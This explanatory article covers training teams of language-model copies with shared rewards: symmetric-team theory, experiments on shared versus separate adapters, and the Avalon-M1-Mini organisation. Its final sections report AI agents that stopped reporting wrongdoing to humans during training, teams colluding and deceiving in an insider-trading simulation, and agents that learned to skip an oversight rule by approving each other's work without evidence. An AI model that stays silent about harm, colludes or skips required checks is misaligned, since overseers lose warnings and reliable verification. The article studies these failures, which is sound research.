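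Individual rewards did better, however, in the crafting experiment with Recursive Agent Optimization, where the trainer could check each copy's task separately. Without such a check, credit has to come from reruns or another model's judgement, and both take computing time. The trainer could instead spend that time on more ordinary episodes. Doubling the number of episodes would halve the variance of a broadcast update without changing its expected direction.

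## How the same weights behave differently in different roles

Every role's part of the update changes the same weights, however the trainer divides the credit. The model must write a plan in one transcript and criticize it in another, and it can do both because each role has its own prompt and history. It can therefore learn to behave differently in each kind of context, which is called *specialization by context*.

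In one version of Zeng and colleagues' voting team, a single adapter on a 1.7-billion-parameter model served as three voters and an aggregator. The model wrote an average of 2,241 tokens of mathematics as a voter and only 163 tokens as the aggregator. It also learned to side with the majority more often, which only the aggregator needs to do. When two voters agreed and the third did not, the aggregator sided with the pair 89 percent of the time, up from 73 percent before training.

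### When two copies have to choose differently

Specialization by context is impossible if the contexts are the same. Suppose two copies of a model must cover two jobs, A and B. They receive identical prompts and can't see each other's choice, and the team scores 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. Since the weights and the context are the same for both, each copy chooses A with the same probability $p$. The expected reward and its slope are

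$$J(p)=2p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=2-4p$$

At $p=0.7$ the slope is −0.8, so training lowers $p$ until it reaches 0.5, where the team succeeds half the time. The copies sample independently, so they may choose differently by chance, but no change to the weights can make one copy favour A and the other B. Two policies with separate weights could succeed every time. The best success rate for identical copies falls as the team grows. If $n$ copies must cover $n$ jobs, it is $n!/n^n$, which is 22 percent for three copies and less than 4 percent for five.

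A label in each prompt, such as "you are worker 1" and "you are worker 2", removes the limit. To see how the same weights can use it, consider a model with just two weights, $u$ and $v$. It gives choice A a score of $u+v$ in worker 1's context and $u-v$ in worker 2's, and the function $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability:

$$p_1=\sigma(u+v),\qquad p_2=\sigma(u-v),\qquad J=p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$$

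Both copies have the same $u$ and $v$. With $u=0$, the team succeeds 50 percent of the time when $v=0$, 61 percent when $v=1$ and 91 percent when $v=3$. As $v$ grows, the success rate approaches 100 percent.

This model also illustrates *interference* between roles. At $u=0$ and $v=1$, worker 1 leans toward A and worker 2 toward B, and the team would gain if each leaned further. Worker 1's episodes therefore push $u$ up with a slope of 0.09, while worker 2's push it down with equal strength, so the two cancel. Both workers' episodes push $v$ up, and those slopes add to 0.18. Roles interfere through weights like $u$, which change behaviour the same way in every context, and specialize through weights like $v$, whose effect depends on the context. In a real network with billions of weights, many probably contribute to both interference and specialization.

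The model may take a while to start using a label during training. If both workers choose at random, neither gains by leaning toward one job, so at $u=v=0$ the expected slope is zero for both weights. But once $v$ is slightly above or below zero, the update pushes it further from zero. The randomness of a small batch is enough to start this process, so which worker gets which job is a matter of chance.

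Copies of a model can take different roles without labels if they see different histories. If the second copy sees which job the first one chose, the rule "take whichever job is left" gives a perfect score even though both have the same instructions. A lead agent can also give its subagents different contexts by sending each one a different subtask. The limit of 50 percent applies to copies that start in parallel from the same prompt and have to coordinate before they exchange any messages.

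### What training to a symmetric optimum guarantees

Without labels, training ends at $p=0.5$. From there, one copy can't improve the team by changing only its own behaviour, because its partner chooses at random and so every choice succeeds half the time. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that this holds for a wide class of teams.

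Their theorem concerns a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Some of the players are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their strategies doesn't change the reward. A strategy profile is symmetric if interchangeable players follow the same strategy, and a symmetric profile is a local optimum if no small symmetric change raises the expected reward. They prove that every such local optimum is a global Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can raise the expected reward by changing its own strategy, whether slightly or drastically, while the others keep theirs.

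The proof relies on small steps. Suppose that one of $n$ interchangeable members could raise the team's reward by $d$ if it switched entirely to some action $a$. Now let all $n$ members shift a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of their probability to $a$. Usually none of them acts differently, sometimes one does, and only very rarely do two or more, so

$$J(\varepsilon)=J(0)+n\,\varepsilon\,d+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

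For small enough $\varepsilon$, the last term is negligible and the reward increases, so the original profile was not a local optimum. This argument uses the same sum of slopes that makes up the gradient of a shared policy's team reward.

Emmons and colleagues apply the theorem to agents trained with shared parameters. Suppose training has reached a symmetric local optimum, and a developer then gives one copy its own weights and keeps training only that copy. The team can't improve, however long this training lasts. To improve the team, the developer would have to update at least two copies.

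The theorem can apply even to roles with different jobs, such as planner and worker, if a strategy is a complete plan covering every role, fixed before the copies learn which role they will have. If each copy is equally likely to receive any role, the choice among such plans is symmetric even though the roles are not. In the game with labels, the shared plan "worker 1 takes A and worker 2 takes B" is symmetric in this sense and always succeeds.

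The theorem doesn't guarantee the best team. In the game without labels, the symmetric optimum is 0.5, but an asymmetric pair scores 1. Emmons and colleagues describe the same problem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers who want to go to different places. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve both groups and 1 if they go to the same place. The best symmetric strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which gives an average of 1.5.

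It also doesn't cover several members changing at once. If one copy moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other to 0.4, their success rate rises to 52 percent, and larger moves in the same directions take it to 100 percent. A second theorem shows when such joint improvements are possible. In *non-degenerate* games, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum among asymmetric profiles if and only if it is deterministic. Non-degenerate roughly means that where the players randomize, doing so affects the result, and where they don't, at most one player is indifferent between its action and another. The coin-tossing optimum is random, so it is unstable. If one copy drifts to 0.6, its partner does best by always choosing B. Copies can drift apart like this if developers later fine-tune them separately, but not while they share the same weights and context.

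A stable optimum may still earn less than the best team. In another example from the paper, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action $a$, and slightly more if one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$. Choosing $a$ is the best symmetric strategy when the extra reward is small enough, and it is stable because every robot would have to change its strategy a great deal to reach the better arrangement.

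To see how common instability might be, Emmons and colleagues ran optimization algorithms on games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best symmetric strategy they found randomized among actions in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on the size of the game. In games built to reward identical choices, it never did. Real tasks for agent teams don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a trained team would be unstable.

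The theorem may not apply directly to a language model. It assumes that each player can move a little probability to any action, where an action may be a plan for the whole episode, but a network may be unable to change its response in one context without changing others. Training may also stop at a point that is not a local optimum in the theorem's sense, and Emmons and colleagues note that it may be impossible to check how close a trained policy is to one. They also prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which one player can gain only a small amount by changing alone if the players' rewards differ slightly or the policy is slightly off the optimum.

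### The measured cost of sharing

The theory shows that identical weights can lower a team's performance, but experiments are needed to measure by how much. Zeng and colleagues trained three workflows: the generator and evaluator, the voting team, and the orchestrator and its workers. They trained each workflow on two tasks with three sizes of Qwen3 model, using either one shared adapter or a separate adapter for each type of role. They ran each of the 36 configurations once.

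Each cell below gives the percent accuracy at the best checkpoint in the first 300 training steps, first with a shared adapter and then with separate adapters. The single-model column gives the accuracy with one response from a model trained alone.

| Task and parameters | Single model | Generator and evaluator | Voting | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6 billion | 31.4 | 29.5 / 39.5 | 28.3 / 28.5 | 31.6 / 36.0 |
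| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 49.9 | 50.5 / 57.6 | 46.5 / 50.9 | 52.3 / 55.5 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 66.6 | 65.8 / 75.2 | 59.4 / 68.1 | 69.6 / 67.9 |
| Code, 0.6 billion | 11.8 | 13.2 / 15.3 | 11.7 / 13.1 | 14.6 / 15.9 |
| Code, 1.7 billion | 19.4 | 16.2 / 22.7 | 16.7 / 18.9 | 19.0 / 21.8 |
| Code, 4 billion | 33.3 | 38.1 / 30.3 | 29.7 / 32.2 | 31.3 / 33.6 |

Separate adapters led by more than 2 points in 13 of the 18 pairs, and the shared adapter led by that much in one. The other four pairs differed by less than 2 points, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a tie. The shared adapter won on code at 4 billion parameters, partly because its run peaked at step 230, whereas the run with separate adapters ended at step 160. At comparable steps, the difference was within noise.

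In the voting team at 1.7 billion parameters, sharing weights lowered the mathematics score by 4.4 points, and the team scored below a single response from the model trained alone. With separate adapters, the team scored only one point above that response, although it made four model calls per problem.

#### Short answers and large gradients

This drawback comes partly from how the trainer averages the loss. Zeng and colleagues averaged each output's loss over its tokens, then averaged over outputs. Every output therefore has the same total weight, so each of the aggregator's 163 tokens has nearly 14 times the weight of each of a voter's 2,241 tokens.

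Averaging also makes the gradient of a long output smaller. The gradients of individual tokens point in many different directions, so over a long output they partly cancel. If they were independent and equally large, the average over $L$ tokens would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$. Counting three voters for every aggregator, this estimate gives the aggregator

$$\frac{1/\sqrt{163}}{1/\sqrt{163}+\sqrt3/\sqrt{2241}}\approx 0.68$$

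or about two thirds of the summed size of the two roles' gradients. Zeng and colleagues measured 76 to 90 percent at different points in training. If every model call contributed equally, the aggregator's share would be 25 percent. The shared weights were thus mostly learning how to choose among solutions, while the voters, who had to find them, improved slowly.

On the code task, the voting team's two roles wrote outputs of similar length, 832 and 875 tokens, and the aggregator's share was 15 to 33 percent. Shared and separate adapters also differed little on code when the researchers compared them at similar steps, except in the generator-and-evaluator team.

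In the matching run with separate adapters, the aggregator's gradient was again about 80 to 90 percent of the total, but it changed only the aggregator's own adapter, and the voters' updates went to theirs. In almost every pair, the shared adapter moved further per training step than any of the separate adapters, so too little movement doesn't explain why it learned slowly.

To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each role's loss by the role's average output length, which shifted the shared gradient toward the voters. The reweighted run reached 90 percent of the gain common to both shared runs by step 136, compared with step 281 for the original. It peaked at 49.2 percent, within noise of the separate adapters' 50.9. Early in training, the voters in the original run had trailed voters with a separate adapter by 7.3 points in accuracy, and reweighting closed 56 percent of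 that gap. Interference between the roles could explain the rest, but a single run can't establish that.

Which arrangement looks better depends on when training stops. The faster run peaked at step 190 and lost 14.5 points by step 300, as its voters' solutions grew longer and more of them reached the length limit. The team with separate adapters fell from 50.9 percent to 40.7 percent over the same steps. By step 300, the original shared team was ahead at 46.5 percent, and it later reached 48.6 percent.

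The decline in the team with separate adapters came partly from how the trainer formed its batches. The three voters each contributed a full batch, so their adapter took three optimizer steps in every round of training. When the researchers merged these into one step, accuracy continued to rise and reached 60.9 percent at step 470, well above the 53.9 percent that the model trained alone reached in its longer run. Because changes to batching and averaging affect the results this much, the original gap of 4.4 points isn't a reliable estimate of how much sharing weights lowers accuracy.

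### A retry strategy split between two roles

Separate adapters helped the generator-evaluator team most on mathematics. The harness limited each response to 5,120 tokens. Training produced a strategy that neither role could carry out alone. The evaluator learned to send back attempts that had reached this limit, and the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when its answer was likely to be right, leaving other problems for another turn.

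The generator therefore became worse at answering in one turn while the team improved. In the 4-billion-parameter model with separate adapters, its first attempts were right 40 percent of the time, down from 47 percent before training. But 98 percent of the first attempts it finished were correct. The later turns corrected 503 of the 838 wrong attempts that had hit the limit, and the team's accuracy reached 75 percent. Before training, the later turns had raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

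The evaluator had mostly learned to recognize unfinished work. It sent back nearly every wrong attempt that had hit the limit, but only 1 of the 11 finished wrong attempts. Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule that retries any unfinished attempt, which made no significant difference at the two larger sizes. At the smallest size, scores were about 5 points higher with the trained evaluator than with the rule, because its critiques often stated the answer.

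With the same fixed rule at 4 billion parameters, the separately trained generator still reached 74.9 percent and the shared one 65.5 percent, so the loss from sharing came from the generator. The shared policy learned the strategy, but more slowly. At 1.7 billion parameters, its later turns added 2.3 points at step 150, 8.6 at step 290 and 15.3 at step 320. With separate adapters, the later turns added 20.8 points at step 260.

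Much of this strategy's value came from getting around the length limit. When allowed up to 15,360 tokens in one response, the single model scored 76.3 percent at 4 billion parameters, slightly more than the team's 75.2. At 1.7 billion parameters, the single model matched the team with a limit of 10,240 tokens. Only the smallest team kept a clear lead, 39.5 percent to 34.6. Still, the experiment shows that a team reward can teach two roles to rely on each other, even when this makes one of them look worse by itself.

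### When the roles pull apart

Two other studies comparing shared and separate policies suggest that the stage of training and the similarity of the roles both matter. Neither used a pure team reward.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher that collects documents and a generator that answers from them. During training, the generator may abstain if the evidence looks insufficient. Let $s$ be 1 if the evidence is sufficient according to an outside check, $v$ be 1 if the generator abstains, and $a$ be 1 if its answer is correct, with each of them 0 otherwise. The two rewards are

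$$r_{\text{searcher}}=s(1-v),\qquad r_{\text{generator}}=s\,a+(1-s)\,v$$

The searcher earns its reward for finding evidence that is sufficient and that the current generator will use. It keeps the reward even if the generator then answers wrongly. The generator earns its reward for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and for abstaining when it isn't.

In the main experiments, one model played both roles. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 47.2 percent on seven sets of questions, while the best earlier methods in the comparison averaged 45.6 percent. Rewarding the searcher instead for the correctness of the final answer lowered the model's average by 1.6 points. The trained model's behaviour also depended on context. It had learned to abstain, but it readily answered when the evaluation prompt told it always to do so.

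Park and colleagues then compared a shared adapter with one for each role on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters later overtook it and kept extending their lead. The researchers suggest that the roles first benefit from each other's data, since some of what they learn is common to both, and that their objectives interfere more as they specialize. This fits the two-weight example, where some changes to the weights help both roles and others help one but hurt the other. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, separate adapters usually learned faster from the beginning. The searcher and generator also had different rewards, so some of the interference may come from conflicting goals and would be weaker under a common reward.

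*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the better arrangement varied with the task and the size of the model. Its training method, AT-GRPO, compares only responses to the same context. At each turn, an agent writes four candidate responses, the trainer compares them with one another, and the episode continues from the one with the highest reward. Each reward is the sum of a team score and a score for the role's own job. In the coding team, for example, a tester earns part of its reward when a correct reference program passes its tests.

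The table gives accuracy in percent on coding and mathematics, again with the shared policy first and separate policies second.

| Benchmark | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 / 24.0 | 30.3 / 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 / 18.6 | 45.8 / 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 / 7.8 | 18.1 / 18.1 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 / 35.2 | 56.8 / 56.6 |
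| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 / 13.3 | 50.0 / 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 / 18.3 | 35.2 / 40.0 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the results to how much the roles overlap. Writing code and writing tests are distinct jobs, so each role benefits from its own weights. In mathematics, one agent reasons directly and the other reasons with a code interpreter, so each can learn from the other's data. This explanation fits the smaller model's results on OlympiadBench, where sharing weights scored 4.4 points higher, but the difference was close to zero for the larger model. On the AIME contests, even the 7-point difference in 2024 is only about two problems out of 30.

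Separate policies can become highly specialized. In a grid path-finding task, one agent writes and runs code while the other checks the output and decides on the moves. After joint training with separate weights at 1.7 billion parameters, the team solved 96 percent of the tasks. When the roles swapped weights, it solved 6 percent, about as few as the untrained model working alone. Agents trained alone and then combined solved 16 percent, so joint training helped a lot here. The two agents respond to each other, like the generator and evaluator of Zeng and colleagues, whose team also benefited from joint training when each role had its own adapter.

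### From small models to large ones

The models in these comparisons had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems, but some of the findings don't depend on size. Two copies of a model with identical contexts can't choose differently more than half the time without communicating. Averaging over each output's tokens also gives a short output as much total weight as a long one. The short-output role's share of the gradient, however, depends on the lengths of the outputs and on how large each token's gradient is, so a developer would have to measure it again for a larger model.

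The amount of interference is much harder to predict. A larger network may have more room for weights that act differently in different contexts. It may also already be good at following role prompts when team training starts, like the two-weight model with $v$ already far from zero. But long training on difficult tasks may require more specialization, and the shared searcher and generator fell behind late in training.

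In Zeng and colleagues' results, the trend with model size differs between teams. On mathematics, as the models got larger, the lead of separate adapters grew from 0.3 to 4.4 to 8.8 points in the voting team. In the team with an orchestrator, it fell from 4.5 to 3.1 points, and at the largest size separate adapters were 1.7 points behind. In the team with an evaluator, the lead went from 10.1 to 7.1 to 9.4 points. One run at each of three sizes is too little evidence to extrapolate from any of these sequences.

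Their setup differs from the training of large agent teams in more than size. The tasks involved no tools or long sequences of actions, and the researchers trained only adapters. Separate adapters also gave a team more trainable weights than a shared one, so some of their advantage could come from extra capacity. Training all of a model's weights could increase, reduce or reverse that advantage, and Park and colleagues leave that question open for their searcher and generator.

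Separate weights also take more memory as models grow. An adapter for each role adds little, but a full copy of a large model for each role multiplies the memory needed, so a developer might accept some loss of accuracy to train and run only one model. Avalon-M1's learned division of labour suggests that a large shared policy can take on quite distinct roles. One would have to train the same organisation again with separate weights to find out how much performance, if any, it lost by sharing them.

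## What one model learned as an organisation of agents

Avalon-M1-Mini has 120 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the largest model in those comparisons, with about 12 billion of them active for each token. The company General Reasoning trained it to work as an *organisation* of up to nine copies that share one set of weights. Zarov and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from collective rewards. They also tested the model at several points in training, which shows how its behaviour changed under a team reward, including behaviour the reward didn't cover.

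### Hiring, messages and a deadline

Each episode begins with one copy of the model, the chief executive (CEO). The CEO reads the task, writes a plan, and decides how many specialists to hire, what each should do, and which tools each may use. The harness sets a limit on hires that varies from zero to eight. The CEO can hire and fire throughout the episode, and it can work on the task itself or wait for the others.

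The agents edit files in a shared workspace and communicate through a message board with topic channels, direct messages and an archive for longer documents. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. It can also read everything that any teammate has read or written. New messages reach an agent at the start of its next turn, so they never interrupt its work.

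In outline, the organisation's reward is

$$R=\sum_k\sum_t r_{k,t}-w\,(b-h)$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is any reward that copy $k$ earned from the task at token $t$, $b$ is the number of specialists allowed and $h$ the number hired. The trainer compares organisations on the same task, usually in groups of 16, and broadcasts the resulting advantage to every token that any copy wrote.

The last term is a penalty for hiring too few agents, with a weight $w$ that depends on the environment. An organisation that may hire eight specialists and hires five loses $3w$. Zarov and colleagues added the penalty to make the model practise working in teams, so training doesn't optimize the task score alone. If two teams may each hire eight specialists and they perform equally well, a team of three gets a lower reward than a team of eight. Frequent hiring therefore doesn't show that the model found hiring useful.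 Smaller penalties apply to malformed and failed tool calls.

For tasks about growing a sum of money, the trainer uses a different advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}-1\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is the logarithm of the factor by which organisation $i$ multiplied its money, and $K$ is the number of organisations in the group. With $\beta=1$, the advantage follows wealth. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it follows the logarithm of wealth, which penalizes large losses heavily. Zarov and colleagues chose $\beta=0.2582$, so on these tasks the team learns to grow its money cautiously instead of maximizing the expected amount. Before a final rescaling, a ruined organisation has an advantage of about −3.9, whereas with the pure logarithm it would be infinitely negative.

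Organisations can benefit from working in parallel because each run has a deadline. An organisation keeps the reward it has earned when time runs out, and many tasks reward partial progress, such as the share of software tests passed. If dividing the work gets more done before the deadline, the organisation earns more. Finishing early earns nothing extra. The time limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five hours at the end, and in a typical training step 35 to 50 percent of runs reached it.

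A broadcast advantage is a noisy signal, and here it covers episodes of up to millions of tokens. Zarov and colleagues used large batches to deal with this, starting at 200 groups per step (about 3,200 runs) and reaching 900 (about 14,400 runs). They consider even these batches small for such a noisy signal, and they don't know whether the method would work with hundreds of agents.

### A gain mostly in speed

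Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent, and scores improved on 12 of them. The average covers four settings, in which the CEO could hire no specialists, or up to two, four or eight, so a quarter of it measures the model working alone. The largest gain was on DRACO-Internal, a test of research reports, where the score rose from 34.7 to 54.8 percent.

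After training, the organisation with up to eight hires beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. Because it also wrote four to eight times as many tokens on most of them, Zarov and colleagues added two controls. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and another copy of the model read their attempts and picked one. The table gives percentage scores for some of the benchmarks, and the last row averages all 14 on which they ran both controls.

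| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation, up to eight hires | Single agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard web searches) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
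| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of 14 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, letting one agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the gain, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from using more tokens. The organisation kept a clearer lead on JobBench, where agents can divide the work. Eight separate attempts did better on web searches, where one of them often succeeds and the selector can recognise the right answer. Organisations didn't help with coding overall, and on Terminal-Bench the eight-hire team did worse than one agent.

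The organisation's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated how long each run took from its longest chain of dependent steps, much as DeepSeek does. On this measure, the long-thinking single agent took about three times as long as the organisation, and the separate agents took about 1.8 times as long. A proof took the organisation 48 minutes and the long-thinking agent 132 minutes.

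Teams also need time to get started. On EdgeBench, a set of engineering and research problems that run for up to 12 hours, the single agent led at first while the teams hired and planned. The teams with up to two and four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours and finished at 19.2 and 19.8 percent respectively, compared with 18.5 for the single agent. The eight-hire team finished at 18.1. These differences are small, so the crossover time is approximate.

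Results from other companies' agent teams also suggest that the benefit is largely speed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes tests from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, in which a team of 100 agents was far ahead of teams of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up with more time. The article also cites contrary evidence from a September study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. On some benchmarks, teams outscored single agents that had ample time, and they completed one task that the single agent never finished.

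None of these comparisons shows what training as a team contributed. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments with the same amount of compute. Their single agent is the same model working alone, which it did for only about a tenth of its training tokens. A model that worked alone throughout training might have scored higher, and much of the rise from 46.3 to 51.8 percent might have come from practice on the tasks.

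### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

The organisations also changed how they worked. In 15 environments where they built software, lead engineers made up about 1 percent of hires for the first 80 steps and 11 percent by the end. In one task, building a football management game, all the specialists in a successful early organisation reported to the CEO. In a late organisation, a lead developer built the first version and others extended it.

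These leads built more than they managed. They spent 6.5 percent of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the other specialists, and made twice as many calls that produced work. Teammates read a lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's, and the CEO also followed progress mainly through the lead.

Plans changed in the same direction. The share of opening plans in these environments that gave each agent a component to build fell from 71 to 36 percent during training. Plans in which one agent built the program while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 percent. The change carried over to three software benchmarks outside the training set, where component-based plans fell from 62 to 17 percent.

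The share of runs with at least one peer review, a message judging a teammate's work, rose from 40 to 67 percent. Some reviews were useful. In one mathematics task, a critic found a counterexample to a lemma, and the team submitted another agent's proof, which received full marks. Other reviews were wrong, including one that misidentified a ring of atoms in a molecule.

Some of this increase could simply reflect longer runs. The average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours as the deadline moved, which gave agents more time to review each other. If the chance of a review had stayed the same in each hour, the share of runs with one would have risen from 40 percent to about

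$$1-0.6^{\,2.5/1.3}\approx 63\%$$

which is most of the way to 67. Agents did put more effort into reviews, however. The number of tokens they spent writing and reading reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour of the organisation's activity.

Longer runs explain much less of the rise in helpfulness. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate grew from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent, while the same calculation predicts a rise to only 18 percent. The shared reward could explain this change, because each agent's tokens earn credit when a teammate makes progress. Deadlines may also have contributed, since an idle specialist can add to the result by taking over part of a teammate's work.

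#### What the harness and the examples supplied

The harness provides the company structure, so the model didn't have to learn it in training. The harness names a CEO, has the CEO plan and assign roles, and gives specialists a tool for reporting to the CEO. At the end of a run, the CEO must review every remaining specialist and score each from 0 to 10. The CEO's central position is therefore part of the design, and these required exit reviews may have made other kinds of review more likely.

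The examples used before reinforcement learning are another influence. Zarov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples produced by another language model, GLM-5.2. They kept this set small so that the model would explore, but reviews already appeared in 40 percent of runs at the start of reinforcement learning. The base model had also learned from human text, in which software companies have lead engineers and testers.

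The harness doesn't require a lead engineer, a central builder or an offer of help, so the growth of these habits is better evidence of learning. Even so, reinforcement learning mostly increased the use of practices that were already available. A hierarchy can also appear without this kind of training. Zarov and colleagues point out that a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with only messaging tools, formed two tiers within a single episode while working on formal proofs, though the same model didn't do so on another task.

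It is also unclear which habits made the organisations more successful. Runs with moderate coordination earned more than runs with very little or a great deal, but harder tasks may require more coordination. To find out whether leads or reviews help, one would have to prevent them in some runs and compare the results.

### Cooperation when others might not cooperate

Zarov and colleagues put ten checkpoints of the model, from steps 50 to 200, through games from economics and social psychology. In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a stag, which requires at least six hunters, and a hare, which pays less but is guaranteed. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent over training, and successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

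The agents' reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff and the risk that too few others would join, but it didn't mention their own interests more often. This caution can sustain itself, because each agent that chooses the hare makes the stag a worse choice for the rest. But hunts succeeded in 49 percent of rounds. They would have succeeded in about 24 percent if each agent had independently chosen the stag 56 percent of the time, so some groups still settled on the stag together.

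In the public goods game, agents decided how much of their money to put into a common fund. They contributed 49 percent at step 50, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and 51 percent at step 200. In a version where agents could punish one another, they contributed 94 to 97 percent throughout. In a third game, agents could spend tokens to harm another team. The share they spent this way fell from 56 percent to about 2 percent, then rose to 10 to 12 percent by the end.

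The team reward thus did not produce a general willingness to cooperate. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation held up where rules enforced it or where it was rewarded within the episode, and declined where it depended on trust. In training, the agents always shared a reward, so they had no need to learn when to trust an agent whose reward differed from their own. The games rewarded each agent separately, which may be why habits from training didn't carry over in any simple way.

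### Refusing to do harm and failing to report it

The oversight tests covered three scenarios, with 30 runs at each checkpoint. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee and could also raise concerns with an independent inspector. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report for a dangerous product. The third was based on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which no agent alerted a human. Other agents in the test pressed the model's copies to join a similar attack.

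| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | No agent did it | Every run | At most 7% of runs, from step 100 | At most 7% of runs |
| Falsified safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38%, at steps 165–170 | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150, then 0% from step 186 | 0% of runs |

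Refusal stayed nearly universal, while reporting to humans fell sharply and stayed low in two scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, reporting returned to 68 percent at step 190, then fell to 53 percent. The difference between steps 50 and 200 in that scenario is not statistically significant.

For most of training, agents still recognized the problem when they failed to report it. Through step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97 to 100 percent of the cyberattack runs. The share fell to 90 percent at steps 186 and 190 and to 70 percent at step 200. But from step 186 the researchers used a different model to play the agents urging the attack, which may have caused this fall. The switch can't explain the loss of reporting, which was almost complete by step 150.

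Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded contact with anyone outside the organisation, though they say their experiments don't isolate the cause. The deadline may also have contributed, since every message that doesn't advance the task uses up time. Reporting recovered in one scenario, which counts against any explanation that predicts a steady decline in all of them.

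The cause may also have little to do with teams. Zarov and colleagues note that in earlier work, single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their task was more complex or they had other options. Without a single-agent training run, nobody can tell whether the same tasks and deadlines would have reduced a single agent's reporting just as much. The published tests also start at step 50, so they don't show how often the model reported before reinforcement learning.

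### Collusion and silence in other teams

All of these results come from one training run, which General Reasoning also evaluated. The company plans to release the model's weights, the harness and the environments, which would let other researchers repeat the tests. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that OpenAI's models now sometimes train alongside other agents, but that account includes no comparable series of tests during training.

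Models can behave worse in a team than alone, even when their weights don't change. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in a simulated insider-trading task, using seven language models. Misaligned actions occurred in 35.4 percent of single-agent runs and 68.2 percent of team runs, and persistent deception in 31.0 and 62.2 percent, respectively. The study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it doesn't show what a team reward would add. The rise in misaligned actions contrasts with Avalon-M1-Mini's steady refusals, though the scenarios differ too much to rank the systems.

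In a more closely related experiment, *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared policy to follow an oversight rule. Two copies of a 27-billion-parameter model solved tasks and judged each other's work over ten episodes. An agent could accept its partner's work only after receiving the full log of how the partner did it. Messages were too short to carry the log, so the rule required both agents to reject. But the game's feedback marked a verdict as correct whenever it matched the quality of the work, and the work was good 87 percent of the time. An agent that ignored the rule and accepted was therefore usually told that it was right.

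The agents soon learned from the feedback in their memory to accept without evidence, and both did so in 65.0 percent of episodes. Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a reward based on evidence. Without the log, accepting earned −1 and rejecting earned 0. With the log, a correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one earned −1. After fewer than 200 training interactions, both agents accepted without evidence in 1.0 percent of episodes, with no detectable change in task success.

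The in-game feedback was the same as before, so training had taught the agents to follow the rule even when feedback contradicted it. They still accepted work when the log did arrive. This result fits the suggestion that Avalon-M1-Mini stopped reporting for lack of a reward, but doesn't test that suggestion, because Luo and colleagues rewarded individual verdicts instead of a team result, and their agents checked each other's work without having to contact a human.

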